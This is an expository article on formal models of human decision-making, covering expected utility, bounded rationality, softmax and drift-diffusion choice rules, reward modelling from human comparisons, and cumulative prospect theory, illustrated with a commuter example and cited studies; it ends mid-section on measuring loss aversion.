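# Modelling human decisions through cognitive limits and biases, and how such models represent uncertainty

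## Why assume limits and biases, and where uncertainty enters

A model of human decision-making is a formal description, usually a few equations or a computer program, that predicts what a person is likely to choose in a given situation. Economists use such models to predict what people will buy, psychologists to test theories of thinking, and engineers to design machines that work around people. Many of these models rest on the assumption that people have goals and beliefs but pursue their goals with limited memory, attention or computing power, or with habits of judgement that make them err in a predictable direction.

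In their review of the field for engineers, Ho and Griffiths (2021) distinguish "forward" models, which predict actions from goals and beliefs, from "inverse" models, which infer goals and beliefs from actions. Inverse models need more care because an observer's conclusions about what a person wants depend on the limits the observer assumes that person has.

### Three models of one commute

Suppose a woman drives home every evening by a back road, although the motorway would usually be faster. Drivers like her are common. Lima, Stanojevic and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding individual routing behaviour*, tracked 526 private cars by GPS for up to 18 months and compared each driver's favourite route for a regular trip with the route recommended by a popular online routing service. In about 53% of cases the favourite was not the service's first choice, though that choice is best only by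 the service's own traffic estimates. The losses are mostly small. Tang, Levinson and Cheng report from their earlier research that fewer than 40% of commuters took the shortest path, but 90% were within five minutes of it.

One way to model the woman is as an ideal maximiser of expected utility. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

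$$EU(a) = \sum_o p(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ an outcome, $p(o \mid a)$ the probability of that outcome given that action, and $u(o)$ its utility. Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes on four evenings out of five and 50 minutes on the fifth, while the back road always takes 28. Utility is minus the travel time in minutes. The motorway has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−50) = −26 and the back road −28, so a maximiser takes the motorway.

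She takes the back road, so a modeller who insists that she maximises has to change the utilities. Perhaps the view is worth more than two minutes to her, or a 50-minute crawl is so unpleasant that it counts as −70, which lowers the motorway's value to −30. Either change makes the back road her preferred route, and that is often the right reading. Tang and colleagues think the simplest explanation of long routes is that people care about more than average travel time. Lima and colleagues list some ordinary reasons: collecting a passenger, stopping at a favourite place, and avoiding streets with crime or heavy traffic.

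A second modeller might ignore her reasons and fit a statistical model to a few months of her trips. This will predict tomorrow's drive very well as long as conditions stay the same, but the past trips will be little help if she changes jobs or the council closes the back road.

The third approach gives her a goal, some beliefs and a procedure for turning them into actions, which modellers call a planner and which includes any limits and biases. Suppose she wants to be home early, met a terrible jam the one time she tried the motorway, and has stuck with the tolerable back road ever since. This model and the love-of-the-view model predict the same choice on every ordinary evening. Their predictions differ once roadworks have forced her onto the motorway for two days. If she loves the view, she will return to the back road afterwards, but if she was misinformed about the motorway, she may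 not.

A strike on the London Underground on 5 and 6 February 2014 came close to that experiment. It closed 171 of 270 stations for at least part of the time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to find 6,946 commuters who had made the same morning journey on all ten working days of the sample before the strike. A week after normal service returned, those who had departed from their usual journey during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely to have switched journeys than the rest. Other ways of deciding whom the strike had affected gave differences of between 1.2 and 2.8 points. Most people went back to their old journey, which fits the preference reading, but a minority had apparently been missing a route they liked better.

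Larcom and colleagues compare two explanations for why the commuters had not looked for a better route sooner. The commuters may have searched sensibly and stopped when further trials no longer seemed worth the trouble, or they may have experimented too little. On a rough calculation from the time saved, the first explanation requires that testing the best untried route for a single day felt like a cost of more than £380, which the economists find implausible. The figure relies on an estimate of the value of commuting time taken from elsewhere, and it assumes that commuters' expectations about untried routes matched the real gains. The economists acknowledge that these expectations may have been too pessimistic, in which case people could have searched reasonably on the basis of a mistaken belief.

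### What the third approach gains and what it risks

Ho and Griffiths say a useful model should predict accurately and generalise to situations nobody has yet observed. Expected utility theory generalises well, since anyone who knows a person's utilities can work out what an ideal maximiser would do in any situation, but experiments since the 1970s have shown that it does not describe people accurately. A catalogue of known errors is more accurate case by case, but it is hard to tell which error will occur in a new setting. Researchers model the planner in the hope that a person's limits stay the same from one situation to the next.

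Assumptions can also compensate for a lack of data. In a 2015 contest to predict choices between gambles, with 90 example problems to learn from, models by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. With more than 10,000 problems, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory. The advantage is therefore limited to small samples, and someone who has a very large record of a behaviour and only wants to predict more of it may not need a theory of the mind.

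The remaining reason is to explain people's choices, which matters when we want to help them. Telling the woman that the motorway is usually clear helps if she has never learned this, but is a nuisance if she takes her route for the view. We cannot tell which is true from a record of her trips.

However, the assumed limit may be wrong. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, point out that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, so a good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism. Suppose the woman takes the back road because her son's school is on it. A navigation app that assumes she is misinformed will conclude that she wants speed and keep routing her away from the school. It will make the same mistake with every new destination, because it carries over a false assumption just as it would a true one.

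### Limits, biases and three traditions

A cognitive limit is a bound on what a person can remember, attend to or compute. A bias is a departure, in a predictable direction, from a stated standard of judgement or choice. For example, a driver who can compare only two routes at a time has a limit, and her mistakes may scatter in all directions, whereas a driver who always overestimates the time on unfamiliar roads has a bias. Limits often cause biases, but showing that someone has one does not establish that they have the other. The field's founders differed in how much they emphasised each.

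Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) criticizes the model of "economic man", who can value every possible outcome, rank them all consistently and, in the usual version, assign each a probability. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations in complex situations. He proposed treating mental limits as constraints on the decision, much as an animal's top speed limits where it can go. A person chooses among the alternatives she considers, which may be far fewer than those available, and she may sort outcomes only into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. In Simon's example, a house seller decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. For two chess positions, Simon estimated that eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ continuations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 when he searched only for a clearly good enough result.

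The phrase "bounded rationality" appeared in 1957. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage that shows how strange the standard of unbounded rationality can be. Under the strict theory, someone who must bet on a remote digit of π should compute the digit first, even when the computation costs more than the prize.

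The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, began instead with the errors. They argued that people judge probabilities by heuristics, meaning mental shortcuts, which usually serve well but sometimes cause severe and systematic mistakes. To call something a mistake they needed a standard, and for beliefs the standard was Bayes' rule. It tells a person how to move from a prior, the probability she gives a hypothesis before seeing some evidence, to a posterior, the probability she should give it afterwards:

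$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\, P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The posterior for hypothesis $H$ is its prior multiplied by how likely the evidence $E$ would be if $H$ were true, divided by how likely the evidence was overall. For example, suppose an urn is either two-thirds red balls and one-third white, or the reverse, with both equally likely at the start. A red ball is twice as likely to come from the mostly red urn, so each red ball drawn doubles the odds on that urn and each white ball halves them. Four red and one white give odds of 8 to 1, a posterior of 8/9. Twelve red and eight white give higher odds, 16 to 1, but most people feel that the smaller sample is stronger evidence because 80% of it is red.

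In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman told people that a group contained either 70 engineers and 30 lawyers or 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and asked how likely it was that one member was an engineer. With no other information, people correctly answered 0.7 and 0.3. When given a description of a man named Dick that contained nothing useful about his profession, they answered 0.5 in both cases. People were able to use the proportions, but something about having a description made them stop, so "bias" fits the finding better than "lack of ability".

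The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected to judging mental shortcuts by the laws of logic. As Collins recounts in *Four perspectives on human decision making*, Gigerenzer instead asks how well a shortcut works in the surroundings where people use it, an approach called ecological rationality. One of his examples is overconfidence. When asked whether New York or Rome lies farther north, people are surer of their answers than their success rate justifies. They are probably relying on a cue such as temperature, and the experimenters had picked cities for which the cue fails unusually often. When researchers draw the cities at random, the overconfidence disappears. Gigerenzer also rejects the idea that people optimise subject to their limits, because working out the best use of limited thought can be harder than the original problem. That objection bears on resource rationality, the view that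 people make the best use of limited computation. Its defenders can reply that evolution or experience may have found the good procedure, so nobody has to calculate it on the spot.

### Choices that follow one another

On a drive home, each turn changes what the driver can do next. Modellers call this a sequential decision problem. It consists of a set of states (where she is), the actions available in each state, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step ("reward" is the usual word for utility in this setting). When the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the solution is a policy that earns the most total reward on average.

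Ho and Griffiths describe an experiment in which people crossed a grid where they lost 2 points on some tiles, lost nothing on others and earned 10 for reaching the goal. A grid like this might have two routes across. The short route takes four moves, and the second and third land on penalty tiles, for a total of 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. The safe route takes eight moves but earns the full 10, so it is the better choice.

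Most models also discount delayed rewards by multiplying a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of waiting. At γ = 0.9, with the first move undiscounted, the long route is worth 4.78 and the short one 3.87. At γ = 0.8, the long route is worth 2.10 and the short one 2.24. A patient person should therefore take the long route and an impatient person the short one, and neither is making an error.

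So far we have assumed that the person sees everything. Under partial observation, she is uncertain about the state and acts on a belief state, the probabilities she gives to the possible states. Suppose the two tiles on the short way either both carry a penalty or are both harmless, and she can't tell which from the start. At γ = 0.9, the short way is now the better choice if she thinks the probability of a penalty is below about 0.73. She updates that probability by Bayes' rule when she finds a clue on the way, so it can be worth using a move just to look around.

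### Five places where uncertainty can sit

The word "uncertainty" covers several different things in these models, some of them in the person's head and some in the modeller's.

1. The person can be uncertain about the world. The driver does not know whether there is a jam tonight, and a model represents this with her belief state. Her information may also mislead her. The correlation between real distances and distances on the London tube map is only 0.22, by a calculation Larcom and colleagues cite, and many passengers still pay to ride between Covent Garden and Leicester Square, which are 260 metres apart. Somebody can reason faultlessly from that map and get on the train.

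2. There can be noise in perception or thought. The driver's sense of how long the motorway takes may come out at 24 minutes on Monday and 29 on Tuesday, with no new information in between. Ho and Griffiths describe a model of people choosing among three snacks in which every moment spent looking at a snack yields one random draw from a bell curve centred on its true worth to them. If the draws are independent, the average of *n* of them has a typical error of σ/√*n*, where σ is the typical error of a single draw. Looking four times as long halves the error.

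3. There can be noise in the choice itself. Here the driver has valued both routes, and the values stay put, but she sometimes takes the worse one anyway. The usual device is the softmax rule, which makes better options exponentially more likely, with one number, the rationality parameter β, for how reliably she picks them. More time to look does not reduce this noise, so varying the time people have is one way, at least in principle, of telling it apart from noisy perception.

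4. The modeller can be uncertain about a person's parameters. Somebody who watches a player take the safe way across the grid, and who trusts the rest of the model, learns that her γ is above roughly 0.83. Whether it is 0.85 or 0.99 remains open, and repeating the same grid will not settle it if she chooses without noise. A grid with a longer detour would. Modellers can handle this kind of ignorance with Bayes' rule as well, by starting from a prior over γ and updating it after each observed choice.

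5. The modeller can be uncertain about which model is right. The regular commuters in London before the strike might have been contented, put off by the trouble of searching, or too pessimistic about the alternatives, and no quantity of ordinary mornings would have told these apart. Further data of the same kind can even make matters worse, since they narrow the estimates inside a model that is wrong to begin with.

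The same mathematical term can represent more than one kind of uncertainty. Some traffic models add a random term to each route's expected travel time, partly to represent preferences the modeller does not know, as Lima and colleagues explain. The resulting model looks the same as one of a driver who chooses erratically. But the driver may take the same road every night for a good reason, in which case the randomness reflects only what the modeller doesn't know.

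## Random error in choice: the softmax rule

The simplest way to allow for human error is to suppose that people usually choose the best option but sometimes slip, and that they slip more often when the options are close in value. The softmax rule puts this into a formula. If option $i$ has value $u_i$, a person chooses it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta u_j}}$$

Suppose a person chooses between two options, worth 2 and 1. When the rationality parameter β is 0, she picks at random. At β = 1 she chooses the better option with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%, and at β = 3 with probability 95%. As β grows further, her choices approach those of an ideal maximiser. With only two options, the formula for the probability of choosing the better one simplifies to $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$, where Δ is the difference in value.

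The rule depends only on the difference in value between the options, so options worth 102 and 101 also give 73%. Because β multiplies this difference, its numerical value depends on the units. For the driver of the last section, the motorway is better by two minutes on average. If she takes it on 73% of evenings, β is 0.5 per minute, or 30 per hour. We can infer only the product of β and Δ from choices alone, so we can't distinguish someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from someone who cares little but chooses carefully.

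Economists call the softmax rule the multinomial logit, roboticists call it Boltzmann rationality, and the two-option version is the Bradley–Terry model. Game theorists built the rule into quantal response equilibrium, which a later section covers.

### Where the formula comes from

In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce started from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on the other options available. It follows that each option has a positive weight and that people choose it with probability proportional to that weight. If the weight is the exponential of β times the option's value, the result is the softmax rule. At β = 1, adding a third option worth 0 to the example changes the probabilities to 67%, 24% and 9%, but people are still 2.72 times as likely to choose the best option as the second best.

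The economist Daniel McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that he drew on Luce and on earlier work by Thurstone and Marschak to make a practical tool for studying choices between distinct alternatives. In such models, each option's value has a random part, $U_i = u_i + \varepsilon_i$, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the random parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities follow the softmax rule exactly, and β is larger when the draws vary less. $\varepsilon_i$ can represent an error in valuing the option, but McFadden had in mind a population with varied tastes, so a low β may mean only that people's tastes differ.

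In another derivation the errors are worth making. Bhui, Lai and Gershman (2021), in *Resource-rational decision making*, start from the idea that fitting one's action to the situation takes mental effort. They measure the effort by the mutual information $I(a;x)$ between the situation $x$ and the action $a$, which is the amount an onlooker could learn about the situation by seeing the action. A driver who takes the same road in all traffic has a mutual information of zero. The person maximises β times her expected value minus this cost, and the best policy is

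$$p^*(a \mid x) \propto p^*(a)\, e^{\beta v(a,x)}$$

where $v(a,x)$ is the value of the action in that situation and $p^*(a)$ is how often she takes the action overall. This is the softmax rule with an added pull towards habit, and β is now an exchange rate between value and mental effort.

The habit term can have a strong effect. Suppose the driver, with the same travel times as before, can find out before leaving whether the motorway is clear or jammed. Under the plain softmax rule with β = 0.1 per minute, she would take the motorway on 69% of clear evenings and 10% of jammed ones. With the habit term, the figures are 86% and 24%. At β = 0.02, her best policy is to take the motorway every evening without checking. So a low β makes her choices rigid in this model, instead of erratic as under the plain rule. Bhui and colleagues offer this as one reason people tend to repeat their earlier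 choices.

Psychologists who study reaction times have a third derivation, the drift-diffusion model. A person deciding between two options keeps a running tally of the evidence, which starts at zero and jitters at random while drifting towards the better option. She chooses when the tally reaches an upper boundary $b$ or a lower boundary $-b$. If the drift $v$ equals the difference in value and the jitter is standard Brownian motion (a continuous random walk), the probability of choosing the better option and the average time taken are

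$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

as Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) show in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*. The first formula is the softmax rule with β = 2b, so β measures the person's caution. For options worth 2 and 1, a boundary of 0.5 gives the better option 73% of the time after an average of 0.23 units of time. A boundary of 1.5 gives 95% but takes 1.36 units, nearly six times as long. The randomness arises while she is still weighing the options, so thinking for longer reduces it, unlike pure choice noise.

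### What response times add

The drift-diffusion model can also separate how much someone cares from how carefully they choose. Suppose one person has a value difference of 1 and a boundary of 0.5, and another has a difference of 0.5 and a boundary of 1. Both choose the better option 73% of the time, but the second takes four times as long.

If each choice of the better option scores +1 and each choice of the worse one scores −1, then under the model the average score divided by the average time equals $v/b$. The choice frequencies give $bv$. The quicker person has an average score of 0.46 and an average time of 0.23, so $v/b$ is 2. She chooses the better option 73% of the time, which implies that $bv$ is 0.5. Multiplying the two gives $v^2 = 1$, so $v$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.5.

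Echenique and colleagues tried this on an existing experiment in which 100 people each made about 141 choices between a sum of money now and ten dollars later. They fitted a separate model to each person's first 100 choices and predicted the rest. The model mispredicted 6.3% of those choices when it used response times and 7.5% when it didn't. A rival model, in which the two options race to a threshold, got 12.2% wrong. Using response times also raised the estimated discount factor for almost 90% of the participants, so ignoring them would make people look slightly less patient than they are.

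The model predicted the times themselves less well. About 95% of them fell within one standard deviation of the predicted average. If the model were right, that figure should be well under 90%, so the model overstated how much people's times vary. The basic model also implies that wrong choices take as long as right ones, whereas in some hard tasks wrong choices are faster. Psychologists handle this by letting the tally start at a random point, and Echenique and colleagues prove that the average score divided by the average time still equals $v/b$ with a random start.

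### Duplicate options

Luce's axiom has an awkward consequence when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and does each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. She doesn't care about the colour, so she should still drive half the time. But the softmax rule treats the blue bus as a new option and predicts that she will choose each of the three a third of the time.

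In McFadden's version, the formula fails because it requires each option's random part to be independent of the others. The random parts for the two buses are correlated, since anything that makes the red bus unappealing this morning makes the blue bus unappealing too.

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested whether people behave as the rule predicts. They asked online participants to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A different group saw the same left-hand path and three similar ones on the right. Given the first group's choices, the softmax rule predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did.

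The study's own model divides each path's softmax weight by a measure of how many similar paths there are. On the bus problem, it would count each colour as half an option and leave the probability of driving at 50%. In the experiment, it predicted 47.5% for the second group, and the observed 41% did not rule this out. But that group had only 37 people, so the result is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about a quarter to a little over half, which makes the study better evidence against the softmax rule than for the replacement.

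The problem matters most when there is no predefined list of options. A person can reach for a cup in a continuum of ways, most of them nearly identical to others. A robot's predictions of the movement therefore depend on how many near-copies of each it happens to consider. The number of options matters even when they are all distinct. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), an AI that models people as softmax choosers limits how many options it offers them. Under one natural setting, the limit is about 19 options for someone with β = 3.

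### One β for easy and hard choices

Under the softmax rule, accuracy depends only on the difference in value between the options. But picking the better of two sandwiches is easier than picking the better of two mortgages, even when the difference in value is the same.

Suppose someone gets easy choices right 95% of the time and hard ones 73% of the time, and the true difference in value between the options is always 1. A modeller who fits a single β to an equal mixture of these choices will get about 1.67. If the modeller then uses that β to infer values from the choices, they will mistake ease of choice for strength of preference and conclude that the options differ in value by 1.8 in the easy choices and 0.6 in the hard ones. A later section discusses the consequences of such errors.

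One remedy, proposed in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024), is to replace the constant β with a function β(s) of the situation the person is in. The modeller must then learn a whole function from the same choices. If both β(s) and the values are free to vary, erratic choices in some situation could mean that the person finds it difficult or that she hardly cares about the outcome, and the modeller can't tell which from those choices.

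### Mistakes that persist

The rule also treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but she takes A four days in a row. An observer who uses the softmax rule and is certain that she only wants a short walk will make the same forecast for the fifth day as for the first, that she will probably take B, whereas most people would expect her to take A.

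Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to apply the softmax rule to whole policies rather than to single choices. A policy π has the prior probability

$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward it earns on average. The observer then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as the person acts.

A simplified example with two routes shows the effect. The three possible policies are to always take B, always take A, or toss a coin each morning. If $J$ is 0, −1 and −0.5 respectively, and β is 2, the prior probabilities are 67%, 9% and 24%, and the chance of seeing A on the first day is 21%. Four days of A rule out "always B" and make the coin much less likely, since a coin would produce that run only one time in 16. "Always A" now has a probability of 85%, and the forecast of A for the fifth day is 93%. Under the ordinary softmax rule, the forecast would not have changed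 since the first day.

A realistic number of situations allows far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate them. They tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare soup together, in three kitchen layouts. Each model had to predict a player's next action from the actions so far in a game of about three minutes. The ordinary softmax model did no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a behaviour-only model trained to imitate recordings of other players, although it needed no recordings in advance, only the rules of the game and the players' goal.

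Part of the gap arose because most of the recorded actions consisted of standing still, so a model could score well just by predicting that. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed those actions, the softmax model improved but still did worse than the other two. They also trained artificial players to cooperate with a simulated human. Players trained with the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained with the softmax model, but giving them a memory of their partner's earlier actions made little difference. This was surprising because adapting to a partner's habits was supposed to be the advantage. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that players with a memory may be harder to train.

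The policy distribution allows for people having habits but does not predict which ones, beyond assuming that habits that reduce reward more are rarer. It can predict a particular error only after that error has been observed, whereas a model of a specific bias can predict the direction of an error in advance.

### Learning from comparisons of AI outputs

AI developers use the two-option softmax rule on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people look at pairs of answers from an AI model and mark the better one. The developers fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score $r$, by assuming that a person prefers answer $x$ to answer $y$ with probability

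$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

They then train the AI to produce answers with high scores. β usually has the same value for every person and every comparison.

Pooling comparisons from people who disagree can make a reward model rank answers wrongly, even if nobody makes a systematic mistake. Suppose one person in four prefers answer A by 5 units and the other three prefer B by 1 unit, all with β = 1. A is better by half a unit on average, but people choose it in only 45% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks B higher, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't correct this.

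*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that response times would solve this if everyone followed the drift-diffusion model with the same boundary, because quick decisions would then reveal strong preferences. The paper also tests the method on the money-now-or-later choices described above, treated as anonymous. The method came closer to the participants' average preference than the standard one did, though both were close. *ResponseRank* (2025) also treats response times as a signal of how strongly people prefer an answer. The practical obstacle is that the standard datasets don't include response times.

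Systematic mistakes are a different problem, and Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, deal with them by giving every comparison its own β:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

Here $D$ is the estimated probability that a bias influenced the person's choice, θ is the level of $D$ at which β falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. With $k$ = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a comparison with $D$ = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, while one with $D$ = 0.8 gets a β of 0.05 and so hardly affects the scores.

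A language model supplies $D$ by judging the answer the person chose. One test problem describes a politically active woman named Linda and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, because it is a special case of the first, but most people choose it. Someone who chooses correctly still gets a high β, whereas lowering β for the whole question would discount that correct answer.

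The main test used about 29,000 problems covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues simulated the labels, marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four, and trained a small language model on them. With a β that varied between comparisons, the model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. With a fixed β it was correct about 1.7% of the time, and the value of β made almost no difference. The formula explains why, since changing β for every comparison at once mostly rescales the scores. When the biased answer was marked as preferred five times out of six, the model trained with a varying β was still correct 53.5% of the time. In a test with only 21 questions, the gain over the untrained model was too small to distinguish from chance.

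The method also needs some correct answers. Horter and colleagues used a set of problems with known answers to choose $k$ and θ, and 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it tended to give the opposite of the right answer. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point on the four where it was close to chance.

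Lowering β lets a modeller ignore a biased choice but does not describe how the person made it. For any positive β, the softmax rule makes the better option more likely to be chosen. It therefore cannot represent someone who reliably picks the worse option, as most people do in the Linda problem, unless the modeller changes the values or probabilities that go into it.

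## Distorted values and probabilities: prospect theory

Prospect theory explains predictable errors by assuming that people add up the values of the possible outcomes, but value gains and losses instead of final positions and replace probabilities with distorted weights. Kahneman and Tversky published the first version in 1979. Modellers usually use the revised version, cumulative prospect theory, from *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992). Tversky and Kahneman offer it as a description of how people choose, not as advice.

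### Gains and losses

In the standard theory, utility depends on where a person ends up, for example on her total wealth. In prospect theory, value depends on the change from a reference point, which is often her present situation. A change of $x$ dollars has the value

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

When α is below 1, each further dollar gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. The parameter λ measures loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers separately for 25 graduate students, and the medians were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. A gain of $100 is then worth 57.5 and a loss of $100 is worth −129.5. (They let α differ between gains and losses, but the median was 0.88 for both.)

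### Decision weights

The theory then multiplies each value by a decision weight. For a gamble with a single prize, the weight depends on the probability $p$ of winning it:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{c}}{\left(p^{c} + (1-p)^{c}\right)^{1/c}}$$

If $c$ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The students' median $c$ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With the median for gains, a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.13, an even chance 0.42 and a 95% chance 0.79. The curve is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle, so going from no chance to a 5% chance adds 0.13 to the weight, while going from 50% to 55% adds only 0.03. The students could read the true probability on the screen, so the weights are not mistaken beliefs.

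For a 5% chance of winning $100, the value of the prize is 57.5, and multiplying it by the weight of 0.1316 gives 7.57. The certainty equivalent is the sure sum with the same value, which is 7.57 raised to the power 1/0.88, or $9.98. This exceeds the expected value of $5 entirely because of the weight, since α alone would lower the certainty equivalent to $3.32.

In the experiment, students chose between a gamble and each of seven sure amounts, then between the same gamble and more closely spaced amounts around the point where they had switched. The table compares predictions from the median parameters with the median answers.

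| Gamble | Expected value | Predicted certainty equivalent | Students' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $10 | $14 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $77 | $78 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$83 | −$84 |

People seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern. This pattern would explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

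The students received a flat $25 whatever they chose, so they may not have tried hard. Tversky and Kahneman respond to this concern by citing an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata, in which master's students in Beijing earned about three times their normal monthly income in a single session. Even at the highest stakes, these students priced a 5% chance of winning at three times its expected value on average. These were selling prices, which tend to be higher than values inferred from choices, but high stakes clearly did not stop the students from overvaluing small chances of winning.

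The estimate of λ, 2.25, rests on less evidence than the estimates of the other parameters. λ multiplies the value of every loss, so it cancels out when people choose between a sure loss and a gamble with only losses. Only six of the 64 problems mixed gains with losses. The median student wanted an even chance of winning $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100, whereas the median parameters imply $274. So 2.25 is not the ratio of gain to loss that people demand, although writers often treat it that way.

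### Why "cumulative"

The 1979 theory weighted each outcome's probability separately, which leads to absurd results when there are many outcomes. For example, in a gamble with 20 equally likely prizes from $81 to $100, each prize has a 5% chance and would get a weight of 0.13. The weights would add up to 2.6, and a gamble that cannot pay more than $100 would be worth about $270 in cash.

The 1992 theory ranks the prizes and applies $w$ to the probability of winning each prize or a better one. The best prize gets a weight of $w(0.05)$, or 0.13. The second best gets $w(0.10) - w(0.05)$, or 0.05, and so on down to the worst, which gets 0.21. The weights now add up to 1, and the best and worst prizes get more weight than their probabilities. The theory treats losses the same way, starting from the worst.

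### Which reference point?

The same person can make opposite choices from different reference points. For the driver in the earlier example, the motorway takes 20 minutes on four evenings out of five and 50 on the fifth, while the back road always takes 28. If her reference point is her usual 28 minutes, the motorway offers an 80% chance of gaining 8 minutes and a 20% chance of losing 22. With the median parameters, which come from money gambles and are only illustrative here, the motorway is worth 3.8 − 8.8 = −5.0. The back road changes nothing and is worth 0, so she takes it, even though she doesn't love the view and judges the traffic correctly.

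Suppose she instead measures gains and losses from the 20 minutes a clear motorway takes. The back road is now a certain loss of 8 minutes, worth −14.0, and the motorway is a 20% chance of losing 30 minutes, worth −11.5, so she takes the motorway.

Tversky and Kahneman admit that they have no formal theory of how people frame a choice, so the modeller has to guess the reference point, and the guess can be wrong even in a laboratory. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout (2016) gave undergraduates and MBA students gambles with real money, some presented as losses. Most of the students behaved as if they judged the gambles by the net payment they would leave with. Someone who starts with $50 and loses $20 still leaves with $30, and if she sees that as a gain, loss aversion doesn't apply.

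### Adding a choice rule

The theory so far is deterministic, because it assumes that a person always takes the gamble with the higher value. But *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie* (Stott, 2006) reviewed eight papers in which people faced the same pair of gambles more than once, and they typically reversed 10% to 30% of their choices. To fit such data, modellers have to add a choice rule, most often the softmax rule. For example, $8 in cash has a value of 6.23 and the 5% chance of $100 has a value of 7.57, so under the softmax rule a person would take the gamble 79% of the time at β = 1, but only 53% of the time at β = 0.1.

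Stott tested how much these decisions matter. He combined eight value functions, eight weighting functions and four choice rules into 256 versions of the theory, and fitted each to the choices 96 people made from 90 pairs of gambles. The best version used the power function above, a one-parameter weighting function by Drazen Prelec and the softmax rule. But the best-fitting value or weighting function depended on the choice rule, so we can't judge the parts of the theory separately.

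The estimates also differed a lot from those of 1992. Stott's median for α was 0.19, compared with 0.88 in 1992, so doubling a prize multiplies its value by only 1.14 instead of 1.84. He suggests that possible reasons include his choice of questions and his use of prizes of up to £40,000, which he scaled down to a few pounds for payment. Applying one study's estimates to a new setting therefore carries a considerable risk.

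Even comparing two people's β is difficult, as Stewart, Scheibehenne and Pachur show in *Psychological parameters have units*. Suppose Ann has α = 0.88 and β = 0.1, and Bob has α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, with amounts in dollars. Ann appears to choose more carefully. If we write the same amounts in cents, every value grows by a factor of 57.5 for Ann and 10 for Bob, and each person's β must shrink by the same factor to keep their behaviour unchanged. Ann's β is now 0.0017 and Bob's is 0.005, so Bob appears to choose more carefully.

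### Can we measure one person's loss aversion?

Many experiments estimate λ by offering people a series of coin tosses, such as "win $20 or lose $10", which they can accept or reject. Suppose a man accepts this one half the time. If α is 1 and he cares only about the amounts, the loss must weigh twice as much as the gain, so λ is 2. But he may also be reluctant to gamble at all. Walasek and Stewart, in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual’s Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, allow for this with an extra term in the choice rule. If we write his reluctance as $h$ dollars, the probability that he accepts a toss with gain $G$ and loss $L$ is

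$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(G - \lambda L - h)}}$$

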